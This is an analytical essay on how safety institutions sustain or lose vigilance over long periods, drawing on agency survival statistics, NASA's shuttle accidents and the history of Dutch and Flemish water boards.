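# How Safety Institutions Can Stay Vigilant for Centuries

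## What vigilance means and how long it has to last

Institutional vigilance is an institution's continuing ability and readiness to notice a danger and act on it in time. It is hardest to sustain when the danger outlasts the careers, companies and governments of the people who created it. Radioactive waste is the standard example. Spent nuclear fuel contains cesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of the original remains after 300 years. It also contains plutonium-239, whose half-life is about 24,000 years. Unless engineers bury the fuel so well that nobody needs to guard it, people have to inspect the containers, keep intruders out and remember why they are doing so. The cesium alone makes this necessary for about 300 years.

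Waste of this kind is a long-lived hazard, meaning a danger that people must manage for longer than its creators will live. An institution here is an organization, or a series of organizations that pass on the same duty, together with the rules, money and habits that outlast any one member. To be vigilant, an institution must be able both to notice the danger and to act in time. A monitoring station that records a leak but has neither the budget nor the authority to get it fixed isn't vigilant. A lapse is any period in which the institution would fail to notice the danger or fail to act in time, whether or not the danger arrives. Lapses are hard to see because ten quiet years look the same from outside whether or not the guards were alert.

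Political scientists have a related term, institutional constancy, for keeping a promise over such periods. LaPorte and Keller (1996), in *Assuring institutional constancy*, use it to mean adhering faithfully to a commitment, and acting on it effectively, over many generations of staff. They describe it as an increasingly important political requirement for running hazardous systems in the United States and set out what an organization would need to meet it.

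A constant agency keeps delivering the outcome it promised, even if that means changing its procedures, whereas an inert one only repeats them. If the groundwater under a waste site shifts course, for example, constancy means drilling new wells rather than continuing to sample the old ones. Seven generations of staff who each serve twenty years cover about 140 years, which is very long for a government program but less than half of the cesium's 300 years.

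### Surviving without keeping watch

An organization can outlive its job. The US government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, and the reserve lasted into the mid-1990s, decades after the airships had gone. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) mentions it alongside the US Bureau of Mines, which was founded in the early twentieth century to make mine work safer. In 1973 the government created a rival agency to regulate and inspect mine safety. The Bureau carried on until 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its money and closed it within three months. In 1990, the Bureau's existence was not evidence that the government was inspecting mines, because inspection was the other agency's job.

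An organization can also be abolished while its duties continue. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a transport regulator, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions, as Lewis (2002) notes in *The Politics of Agency Termination*.

So survival figures can overstate or understate vigilance. They are still the best place to start, because government manuals record when agencies end, but there is usually no record of when vigilance lapsed.

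### How long agencies and companies last

For decades, scholars of bureaucracy assumed that government agencies rarely disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in 1976 by comparing the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to Boin and colleagues, 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, which is about 0.3% a year. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving if it had "uninterruptedly maintained organizational boundaries", so a bureau could change its work entirely and still count.

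Kaufman admitted that the sample favored continuity. Lewis explains that two snapshots fifty years apart miss every agency that was both created and ended between them, and that Kaufman looked only inside executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere. Lewis instead listed the 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and a few other types. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59%, although the article prints 62%. An agency counted as dead if the government had eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function had all changed. Renaming alone did not count, nor did moving the whole agency into a larger one.

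Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so they died at a rate of about 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a review of twelve studies, puts Lewis's rate at only 1.2% a year, and their encyclopedia entry *Organizational Demography* (2017) gives an average of about 1.5% across the literature. The review's figure is lower because it divides the share of agencies that died by the length of the study, as if every agency had existed from the start, when many were founded late and had little time to die. The 3.8% rate is therefore the better estimate of an agency's risk of dying in a given year.

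Estimates of how long agencies survive depend about as much on how death is defined as on which agencies are sampled. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies created early in Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, from 1933 to 1936, and found that only 16 still existed in 2007. More than half had not lasted beyond 12 years. But they counted any merger or split as a death, so two inspectorates that merged would be counted as dead even if the same inspectors kept visiting the same sites. This is a reason to check what happened to a safety body's inspectors before reading much into the survival rate.

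Companies die even faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, counting a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. The half-life was about ten years, and the risk of death was roughly the same at every age. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together only 8%.

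A British study by Geoff Meeks and Geoffrey Whittington found the same half-life over a longer period. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), which summarizes their work, only 19 of 1,513 listed companies survived as independent businesses from 1948 to 2018, and takeovers accounted for 83% of the disappearances. Meeks and Whittington conclude that such odds cast doubt on companies' long-term promises, such as a promise to clean up a nuclear power station. A buyer would normally inherit the legal duty but would have no obligation to keep the people who understood the site.

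### The arithmetic of lapse and repair

A simple calculation illustrates how hard it is to avoid a lapse for centuries, though nobody has measured the rate at which institutions lapse. Suppose an institution has the same chance *p* of lapsing every year. Its chance of getting through one year without a lapse is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table gives that chance for several values of *p*. The top row uses the death rate of Lewis's agencies, treating each death as a lapse.

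| Chance of a lapse each year | No lapse in 50 years | No lapse in 140 years | No lapse in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 14% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 61% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An institution with a 1% chance of a lapse in vigilance each year has better than even odds of going 50 years without one, but only a one in twenty chance of going 300 years. To have a 90% chance over 300 years, it must reduce the yearly chance of a lapse to about 0.035%, or roughly one lapse every 2,850 years. Nobody could confirm that an institution had achieved this, because that would require observing many similar institutions for a very long time.

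If someone can find and repair lapses, the share of time an institution spends vigilant depends on how quickly they do so, as well as on how often it lapses. Suppose an institution keeps watch for 30 years on average before it lapses. The share of time it is vigilant is the average length of a watch divided by the sum of that length and the average delay before repair. With a ten-year delay, the share is 30/40, or 75%. With a one-year delay, it is 30/31, or 97%. Over three centuries, that means about 75 unguarded years with the ten-year delay and about ten with the one-year delay, even though the institution is equally prone to lapse in both cases.

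Better prevention could achieve the same improvement, but if repair still took ten years, the institution would have to go 300 years between lapses, instead of 30, to reach 97%. The share depends only on the ratio of the time between lapses to the time repair takes, so making repair ten times faster has the same effect as making lapses ten times rarer. Faster repair is also much easier to check. An outside inspector can test every year whether the watch is working and time how long a fault takes to fix, but nobody is likely to have records of the same organization that cover 300 years.

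How much this helps depends on the danger. If one unguarded day is enough for a catastrophe, or an adversary is waiting for such a day, the first lapse may be disastrous, and the table above is the right guide. Many hazards are slower. A corroding tank, for example, can take years to contaminate a river, so a lapse can begin and end without harm.

Suppose that a lapse causes harm only if it lasts more than five years, and that the chance of repair stays constant throughout a lapse. If repair takes ten years on average, about 61% of lapses last long enough to cause harm, and four or five such lapses would be expected in 300 years. If repair takes one year on average, fewer than 1% last that long, and the chance of even one in 300 years is about 6%. The institution with the faster repairs still lapses around ten times in three centuries, but it protects people about as well as one with a 90%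 chance of never lapsing. A real organization might also be able to achieve an average repair time of one year.

A lapse in vigilance can't be repaired until someone notices it, and an institution that has stopped paying attention will have trouble noticing that it has stopped. Quick repair therefore depends on someone outside the lapsed part of the organization, or on a test that its staff cannot overlook.

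### What a constant rate leaves out

In practice, an agency's risk of being abolished changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data on postwar agencies and found that this risk rises at first, peaks about five years after an agency starts work, and then declines. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or an accident, and wait until they have learned enough to act because abolishing an agency is costly and hard to undo. A new safety body that looks secure in its second year may therefore have its most dangerous years ahead of it, while one that has reached thirty probably faces a lower risk than the average suggests. In the review by Kuipers and colleagues, most of the studies that tested the effect of old age found that it improves an agency's chances of survival.

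Risks also cluster. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination more than doubled in wartime. It more than tripled when an agency created while one party fully controlled the government later faced full control by the other party. This clustering limits the safety gained by setting up two watchdogs instead of one. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. But two bodies that the same coalition created and the same opponents dislike do not fail independently, so the chance of both failing together could be far higher.

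An average death rate also hides differences between institutions. Daepp and colleagues applied a rate of about 10% a year to an imagined 100 million companies and got roughly 4,500 survivors after one century and none after two. Yet in *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, cites a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old. The comparison is rough, because the death rate comes from companies listed in North America and most of the world's old firms never were. But a mismatch this large suggests that some organizations face risks far below the average, and that the constant-rate formula underestimates their chances of survival.

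The biggest omission in these rates is vigilance. They all measure how often organizations disappeared, mostly because of politics or takeovers. Age seems to protect agencies from disappearing once they are past their first years, but there is no reason to assume that it also keeps them vigilant. An agency that has prevented accidents for forty years has staff who have never seen one, and its budget looks easier to cut with every year that passes without an accident.

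## How vigilance decays in safety systems that seem to work

A long period without accidents can weaken a safety system because people begin to take it as proof that the system is safe. Safety work then looks unproductive, since it costs money every year without visible results, and managers who need savings move its budget to what they regard as core work. Staff loosen their standards a little at a time, and each change that does no harm becomes the starting point for the next. Eventually, warnings that would once have made them stop work seem routine.

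The sociologist William Freudenburg called this decline the atrophy of vigilance. *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a National Research Council report, attributes it to growing complacency and predictable pressure to cut costs, and gives the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an example. In over a decade, more than 8,000 tankers had entered and left the port of Valdez, Alaska, without a catastrophe. Then, around midnight on March 23, 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground with its third mate in control. The Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching their radar screens, and cost-cutting a few years earlier had left them with less powerful radar. The report suggests that the earlier successes may have helped create this situation.

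The record of safe passages was weaker evidence than it looked. At that level of traffic, a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe per passage would mean one catastrophe every five or six years, but the port would still have had about a 14% chance of getting through 8,000 passages without one. At 1 in 8,000, the chance would have been 37%. Some of those passages also took place before the radar cuts, so they were little evidence of how safe the port was afterward.

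The committee expected organizations under financial pressure to cut monitoring early, especially if it had never found anything. Monitoring can also disappear as a side effect of other work. At a storage site in Lewiston, New York, the government planned to put a larger permanent cap over buried radioactive waste. The cap would have eliminated 13 sampling points on the inner perimeter, so a leak would have traveled farther before anyone detected it.

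Warnings can lose their meaning even when the equipment works. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites research on train drivers who face cautionary signals throughout some journeys. Under pressure to run on time, the drivers had gradually reinterpreted the signals so that they could go faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal.

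### What drives the decay

Researchers agree on much of this sequence but not on what drives it. The British sociologist Barry Turner emphasized information. He studied 85 accidents and disasters for *Man-made Disasters* (1978) and found that each had a long incubation period, during which people ignored or misread the signs of danger, often because these conflicted with what everyone believed about the hazard. Freudenburg put more weight on the decline in money and attention given to safety work as time passes after an accident.

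Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that a safety standard can itself shift when people depart from it, nothing goes wrong, and they come to accept the departure as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen even when people follow every procedure and are neither reckless nor dishonest. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the division of work and the layers of management keep information from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

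In Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1997 model, an organization can fail by going broke, overloading its staff or becoming unsafe. Managers try to avoid the first by cutting costs, and workers try to avoid the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both push the organization toward the boundary of safe operation, which is usually the hardest of the three to see. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, argue that hospitals could learn from patients and families how close they are to it. Inquiries into English maternity services have repeatedly found the same failures, despite warnings from families and staff.

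The psychologist James Reason described a cycle in which an organization spends more on protection after an accident. As time passes without another, it trades the extra safety for production, until an accident happens again. Sedlar and colleagues summarize a similar theory by Heimann, in which a new organization mainly fears doing something dangerous. Once accidents become rare, it worries more about wasting money on unnecessary precautions, and it keeps removing them until it has a major failure.

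These theories imply different remedies. If Freudenburg is right, a guaranteed safety budget should prevent much of the decay. If Vaughan is right, a well-funded review board could go on approving dangerous decisions, because it would compare each one with others it had already accepted. On Rasmussen's view, telling people to be more careful would achieve little unless the pressures on them changed. In Reason's cycle, vigilance recovers after an accident and then declines again. NASA is a good test of this because it lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, with a thorough investigation and major reforms in between.

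### O-ring erosion before Challenger

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but when engineers first found some, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes that decision as a turning point. Afterward, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and they accepted more damage each time a shuttle landed safely with worse erosion. According to Sedlar and colleagues, engineers found erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last launch, including nine of the final ten.

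In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded the primary ring and reached the secondary ring behind it. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work got low priority because the erosion was within the range they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return. NASA had once given the joint its highest risk rating. It later lowered the rating because it assumed the secondary ring was a reliable backup, and in the month before the Challenger launch it closed the problem in its tracking system.

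On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended delaying Challenger's launch. NASA managers wanted proof that a launch would be unsafe, which the engineers could not provide because nobody had done the tests. Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. No safety representative had joined the discussion, because nobody had thought to call one. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

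NASA had held its usual formal reviews before the flight, and a congressional committee later concluded that the reviews had worked as designed. They were meant to turn known problems into acceptable risks, and they could not make up for incomplete engineering analysis. Vaughan's theory explains this better than simple neglect does. Freudenburg's theory also has some support, since NASA had cut its safety staff when money was short.

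### NASA's reforms and their reversal

A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident. NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and return the shuttle to flight, in September 1988. On the commission's advice, it tried to improve communication by moving management of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington. It also set up a safety office there. The commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each space center keep its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

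In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle budget by 3 to 5% a year for five years, partly because some people thought it had overreacted to the commission and added too many layers of inspection. By 1994 it had reduced operating costs by 21%, and its own shuttle staff had fallen from 4,031 to 2,959. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended considerably less NASA oversight. The agency's safety advisory panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

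NASA moved management of the shuttle program back to Houston in February 1996. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program from headquarters, argued that the reformed structure had worked for ten years without a mishap, and resigned after losing the argument. Kraft's committee had looked at much the same period and concluded that the shuttle needed less oversight. The flight record alone could not settle the dispute, because years can pass without accidents whether a safeguard is working or unnecessary.

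In the decade before the second accident, the shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the number of headquarters staff working on it fell from 120 to 12. But by early 2000 NASA's leaders had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they announced plans to hire several hundred people.

Outsiders had a more accurate view of the risk. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, cited estimates that 97 to 99% of shuttle flights would succeed. It calculated that at 98%, NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. In 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The shuttle flew 87 missions in a row without a loss after Challenger, but there was about a one in six chance of such a run even if each flight carried a 2% risk. By February 2003 NASA had lost two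 shuttles in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and the design rules required that none of it come loose and endanger the vehicle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which images were available.

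Because crews could replace damaged tiles between flights, managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece broke off near one of the struts connecting the tank to the shuttle. NASA classed this as an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next flight. Officials then closed the case because the tiles had been repaired, with no record that anyone had corrected the cause of the foam loss.

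One of the changes after Challenger made it easier to overlook foam strikes. NASA began to label problems "in-family" if they were within its past experience and "out-of-family" if they were not, so that the more serious ones would get more attention. Foam strikes were common enough to count as in-family, so they got less attention.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit part of a booster. This time managers did not class the event as an anomaly. They made corrective action due after the next flight, then postponed the deadline until after the following one, which was Columbia's last. They were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

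Foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted military images of the wing. Managers canceled the first request and asked the engineers to show that the images were mandatory, but the engineers needed the images to find out whether the damage was dangerous. Safety representatives attended the meetings but only listened and agreed. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

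The Board concluded that NASA had returned to several practices from the time of Challenger: too little concern about unexpected behavior in the vehicle, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. At least one employee held three safety positions. NASA still had no systematic way to track trends, so nobody saw the pattern in the foam strikes. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written increasingly worried documents about the O-rings, but the Board found nothing similar about the foam.

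Some of what NASA learned did last. The redesigned booster joint never caused another accident. NASA also stopped launches, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring or cracked parts that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. Vigilance had therefore decayed selectively and was weakest for problems that seemed to matter only as repair expenses. Unlike the new joint, the management reforms lasted only as long as successive leaders chose to keep them.

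The timing fits Reason's cycle well, with a recovery after 1986, cost-cutting from 1991 and the reversal of a central reform by 1996. The Board's findings are weaker support for Vaughan's theory than they appear because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The budget and staffing figures do not depend on that theory.

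### Starliner

NASA's findings on Boeing's Starliner capsule suggest that one of the old problems persists. In June 2024 several thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. It lost some of its ability to maneuver, then regained control and docked. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. Scientific American reported that Isaacman found the failures of decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware failures.

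Isaacman said that this influence was especially strong during and immediately after the mission. Even so, NASA was cautious about the return. It reviewed the flight data, ran ground tests and brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home safely on another spacecraft. Program goals evidently still affected safety decisions two decades after Columbia, although they did not determine how the crew returned.

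### How often drift ends in disaster

Safety researchers often call this kind of decay "drift", and they have reported it in many industries. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the normalization of deviance in high-risk industries, including hospitals, oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, railways and aviation. Common themes included pressure to produce, a growing tolerance of risk and the absence of bad consequences. In one example, medical staff trying to free the operating room sooner disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anesthesia.

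The review is a useful catalog of ways drift can happen, but it's weak evidence that drift is common. Twenty-one of the 33 studies relied on secondary data, and several of the others were case studies. One researcher did all the coding, and nobody had yet tested the resulting model. Sedlar and colleagues also searched only for papers that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, so most of what they found came from researchers who already thought the idea was useful. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the review as a sign that the same dynamics are characteristic of risk-managing organizations in any field, but the review can't support a claim that broad.

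More seriously, studies of disasters leave out the organizations that drifted without having one. Turner's 85 cases all ended badly, as did Challenger and Columbia. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the theory to AI companies, acknowledge that their historical cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They point out that the full record of an organization's decisions becomes available only after a disaster.

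Suppose ten of 1,000 organizations have a disaster, and investigators find drift in nine of the ten. If 500 of the 1,000 had drifted, 1.8% of the drifters had a disaster, compared with 0.2% of the others, so drift made disaster nine times as likely. If 900 had drifted, the rate was 1% in both groups, and drift made no difference. The ten accident reports would look the same either way, so someone would have to study the other 990 organizations to tell the two situations apart.

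Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether vigilance had lapsed. Investigators who know that foam destroyed Columbia can easily pick out the earlier foam strikes as warnings, but NASA's engineers saw them among many other anomalies, often followed by several flights without trouble. The Board tried to reconstruct how things looked to the engineers at the time, and it rejected the comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette because the people involved didn't know they were gambling with lives. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems will sometimes fail because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. If so, an accident alone does not prove that vigilance had lapsed.

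Records kept before an accident avoid some of these problems, but they can be ambiguous too. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon and others which found that reports of anomalies on shuttle missions fell over time before each of the two losses. Dillon and colleagues think engineers had stopped reporting problems they had come to see as normal, but reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems. An inspector could tell which was happening by checking the damage directly, for instance by comparing the number of dents in the tiles with the number of reports.

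Success does not always lead to neglect, and commercial aviation is the strongest example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a risk of death of about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold in about half a century, while the industry was under constant pressure to cut costs. If vigilance collapsed after every long run of success, the risk should have risen again at some point.

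Part of the explanation is probably that airlines get far more feedback than NASA did. The shuttle flew 113 times in 22 years, while airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults turn up often enough for people to notice and correct them. The United States also has an anonymous system for reporting mistakes without blame, and an accident investigator independent of both the airlines and their regulator. But better engines and navigation also made flying safer, which could hide some loss of vigilance. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed that oversight of a single manufacturer can weaken while the industry as a whole gets safer.

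Aviation's record suggests that decay is avoidable where small failures are frequent and someone is responsible for learning from them. Most long-lived hazards offer much less to learn from. The staff of a well-built waste site might go decades without a single leak, leaving them with even less experience of failure than the shuttle's managers had.

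## What the longest-lived institutions show

Someone designing an institution to guard against a slow danger might reasonably start by copying the few organizations that have lasted for many centuries. In *Deep-time organizations*, Hanusch and Biermann (2020) compared the histories of 12 organizations, each among the oldest of its kind, to find what they have in common. The sample included Sweden's central bank, founded in 1668, the University of Al Quaraouiyine in Morocco, the Imperial House of Japan, the Catholic Church, a Paris hospital, a Hamburg fire insurer and a London cricket club.

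They drew 12 design principles from these histories. Several concern purpose. The organizations served a lasting public need, stuck to it instead of diversifying, and gave people benefits they could see. Jehn, who summarized the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that Cambridge University Press expanded a great deal in the 1980s but kept to research and education. Other principles concern protection. The organizations had elite support from the start, close ties to a state, a home in a safe country, and often some kind of monopoly. When a very large fire nearly bankrupted the Hamburg insurer, a government loan saved it. The remaining principles cover control over decisions, ways of coping with outside shocks, and membership, which was usually selective.

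Hanusch and Biermann call these principles "initial" and say they need support from further research. Some would be hard to test as they stand. One advises involving the public in management, but the Imperial House and Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction company that lasted almost 1,500 years, had strict hierarchies closed to the public. Freemasonry, in contrast, has no worldwide center. If institutions with opposite arrangements all last a long time, the sample gives little reason to prefer any of those arrangements. Jehn scored effective altruism, a young charitable movement, against the list and judged that it met four principles fully and six partly. Many young organizations could probably do as well, and most won't last for centuries.

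The main weakness of the study is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from survivors without looking at similar cases that failed. For example, Sweden's central bank had powerful backers, but so did its predecessor, Stockholms Banco, which had a royal charter and collapsed within about a decade because it issued more paper money than it could redeem. Testing whether elite support helps a bank last would require comparing banks that had it with banks that did not, including banks that failed. A larger sample doesn't solve this by itself. Danko and Rost (2026) use statistics to study Catholic religious orders, but those orders also still exist.

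Luck is also hard to separate from design. Four of the 12 organizations are in the United Kingdom, which has been stable and unconquered for centuries. A cricket club with the same rules might have disappeared in a country that was invaded every few decades.

A bigger problem for anyone designing a safety body is that few of the 12 had to watch for a danger. The fire insurer came closest, and its survival shows mainly that it could pay claims. Some of the principles might even weaken a safety body. A monopoly protects an organization from rivals but leaves none to expose its mistakes, and a watchdog with close ties to the elite may hesitate to criticize them. Benedictine abbeys and Japan's Ise shrine are also very old, but neither exists to prevent disasters. The Dutch water boards have worked to prevent them since the Middle Ages.

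### How the Dutch water boards kept watch

The western and northern Netherlands was once mostly marsh and bog. From the ninth century on, settlers drained the peat to farm it. As Mostert (2024) explains in *The Netherlands*, air entered the drained soil, the peat decomposed and shrank, and the land sank. This made flooding worse, so people dug more drains and built higher dikes, and the land went on sinking. The settlers had created a hazard that their descendants would have to manage for as long as they lived there. Without its dikes, dunes and pumps, more than half of the country would flood, including the homes of about ten million people.

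At first, individual landowners and users maintained the dikes and drains, and local officials checked their work. As the land sank, the problems became too large for villages to handle, and regional water boards took over the supervision. Historians date the first boards to between the eleventh and the thirteenth century. Some began when a count granted a charter, others when communities or local elites joined forces.

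Soens's *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain* describes the early regional boards in Holland as mainly inspectors and judges. Villages did the maintenance, usually by giving each farm a share of it, so the people who judged whether a dike was sound were not the ones who had to pay for repairs. The board members were prominent local landowners, so a farmer who neglected his stretch of dike had to answer to people whose own land might flood.

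From about the fifteenth century, the boards increasingly did the work themselves and taxed landowners to pay for it. Havekes and van Dam (2022), in *Dutch Regional Water Authorities*, describe boards with a chairman (the *dijkgraaf*) and five to seven members. The boards wrote bylaws, issued licenses, carried out inspections, punished offenders, collected taxes and hired contractors. This made the work more professional, but the boards were now inspecting repairs they had ordered themselves. In the nineteenth century, the new Dutch kingdom added an outside check by having the provinces supervise the boards.

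The boards lost their courts in 1841. In return they gained the power to enforce their rules directly and, in an emergency, to act and spend money without waiting for approval. They still have strong powers. Anyone who wants to build, dig or plant on a dike generally needs a board's permission, and since 2012 the boards have been able to impose light punishments for minor violations.

The boards followed a rule the Dutch call "interest, pay, say". Those with an interest in a board's work should help pay for it and have seats in proportion to their interest. The boards raised their own taxes, which they could spend only on their own tasks. In principle, this discouraged landowners from voting for either a weak dike or a needlessly expensive one, since they would live behind it and help pay for it.

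The rule did not make the boards democratic in the modern sense. Until the mid-nineteenth century, members of the regional boards chose new members, or the seats went to the families that ruled the cities. In a history discussed in *Water, Politics, and Society* (Morera, 2023), Milja van Tielhof finds that water management was more open in the Middle Ages than in later centuries. Large landowners gradually took control as money replaced labor in the upkeep of the dikes.

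Still, the boards were very durable. When French-backed revolutionaries dissolved the country's administrative bodies in 1795, the regional boards survived because water management seemed too important to leave unattended. Local taxes, regular inspection and a say for those at risk may keep a safety institution vigilant for centuries. The coast of Flanders, just to the south, is a good place to test that idea.

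### Similar boards in Flanders

By the end of the thirteenth century, water boards along the Flemish coast had an assembly of landowners, a small executive, a uniform land tax and a group of members who inspected the dikes and settled disputes. The boards around Bruges kept annual accounts from the 1280s. In some ways the Flemish boards were ahead of Holland, where villages still did the maintenance themselves.

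They failed repeatedly. Soens reports that 45 parishes disappeared in Zeeland Flanders, one part of the coast, between the end of the thirteenth century and the end of the sixteenth. *Flood Security in the Medieval and Early Modern North Sea Area* (2015) puts the losses at more than 110 villages over a slightly longer period in what is now the Dutch province of Zeeland, which includes Zeeland Flanders.

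Storms broke the dikes, but Soens looks to land ownership to explain the damage. He argues that neither rising seas nor worse storms can explain most of it, and that suitable technology was often available. In one water board, Oude Yevene, the number of landowners per 100 hectares fell from 41 in 1388 to 14 in 1550, and about 1,000 smallholders lost their land. Much of the coast now belonged to abbeys and to townspeople in places like Bruges, who rented it out on short leases. In another board, these two groups owned more than three-quarters of the area in 1530.

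As a result, the people with most to lose from a flood no longer ran the boards. Tenants could lose their homes but had no place in the assembly, which was for landowners, while an owner in Bruges could vote and would lose only rent. By the middle of the sixteenth century the assemblies had also lost most of their importance, although the boards formally kept the same offices, taxes and inspections.

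Soens cautiously suggests that these changes were at least partly responsible for the floods and the lost land. The land was also becoming harder to defend, because people had dug up the peat and damaged the dunes that sheltered the coast. Even so, the Flemish case shows that a safety institution can have its own taxes, inspectors and assembly and still fail badly, which rules out the simplest lesson from the Dutch case. The Flemish water boards have a tradition of more than 700 years, so a study of longevity could count them as a success even though many of the parishes they were supposed to protect are gone.

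### The flood of 1953

The Dutch boards had a different problem, which grew slowly. By 1953 there were about 2,670 of them (Mostert, 2016, *Between arguments, interests and expertise*). Many looked after a single polder, an area of low land enclosed by dikes, and collected too little tax to hire engineers or even to maintain what they had. Meanwhile, the dikes had become much more expensive. The land had sunk, and land reclamation had narrowed the sea inlets, so storms pushed the water higher.

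The rule of interest, pay and say had also stopped working as intended. In many places, the polders on the seafront had to maintain the sea dike, while polders farther inland paid nothing even though the same dike protected them. Suppose a dike protects 500 hectares on the seafront and 2,000 hectares farther inland. If only the seafront owners pay, each of their hectares costs them five times as much as it would if all the owners shared the bill. The inland owners save money by staying out, and the dike is likely to be lower than the owners as a group would want.

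Merging the boards would have spread the cost, and officials sometimes managed it. But owners objected that land with low water taxes had cost more to buy, so equal taxes would be unfair to those who had paid more. Mostert cites a version of this argument from 1839. Farmers also feared higher bills and more bureaucracy, and some board members did not want to lose their positions. The independence that had helped the boards last also made it easier for them to block mergers.

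People in government knew that the dikes were too low. Havekes and van Dam write that the responsible ministry had produced several reports on the problem since the 1940s, but its proposals for improvement did not win political support. The ministry had noticed the danger in time but lacked the money and backing to act on it.

On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm drove the North Sea to record heights. Dikes in the southwestern Netherlands broke in about 150 places, and 1,836 people died. Some gates and sluices did not close properly, and the warnings failed too. The national broadcaster had received reports from Scotland of enormous numbers of falling trees, but it went off the air on Saturday night to observe the Sunday rest. The storm-surge service sent messages by telegram and telephone, but some local officials were not connected to the system and others were out celebrating. Residents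 were used to storm surges, so it was hard for them to tell that this one was different.

During the debate on emergency repairs, members of parliament pointed out that many dikes run by the national government had failed too. The small boards were therefore not solely to blame. Central control had given the state more money and engineers, but it had not guaranteed good dikes.

### What changed after the flood

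The government took charge of the repairs and paid for them. The Delta Act of 1958 then set out a plan to dam sea inlets in the southwest and strengthen the dikes along the rest of the coast. The ministry's earlier reports, whose warnings had been neglected, helped speed up the work. The last large barrier opened near Rotterdam in 1997, 44 years after the flood.

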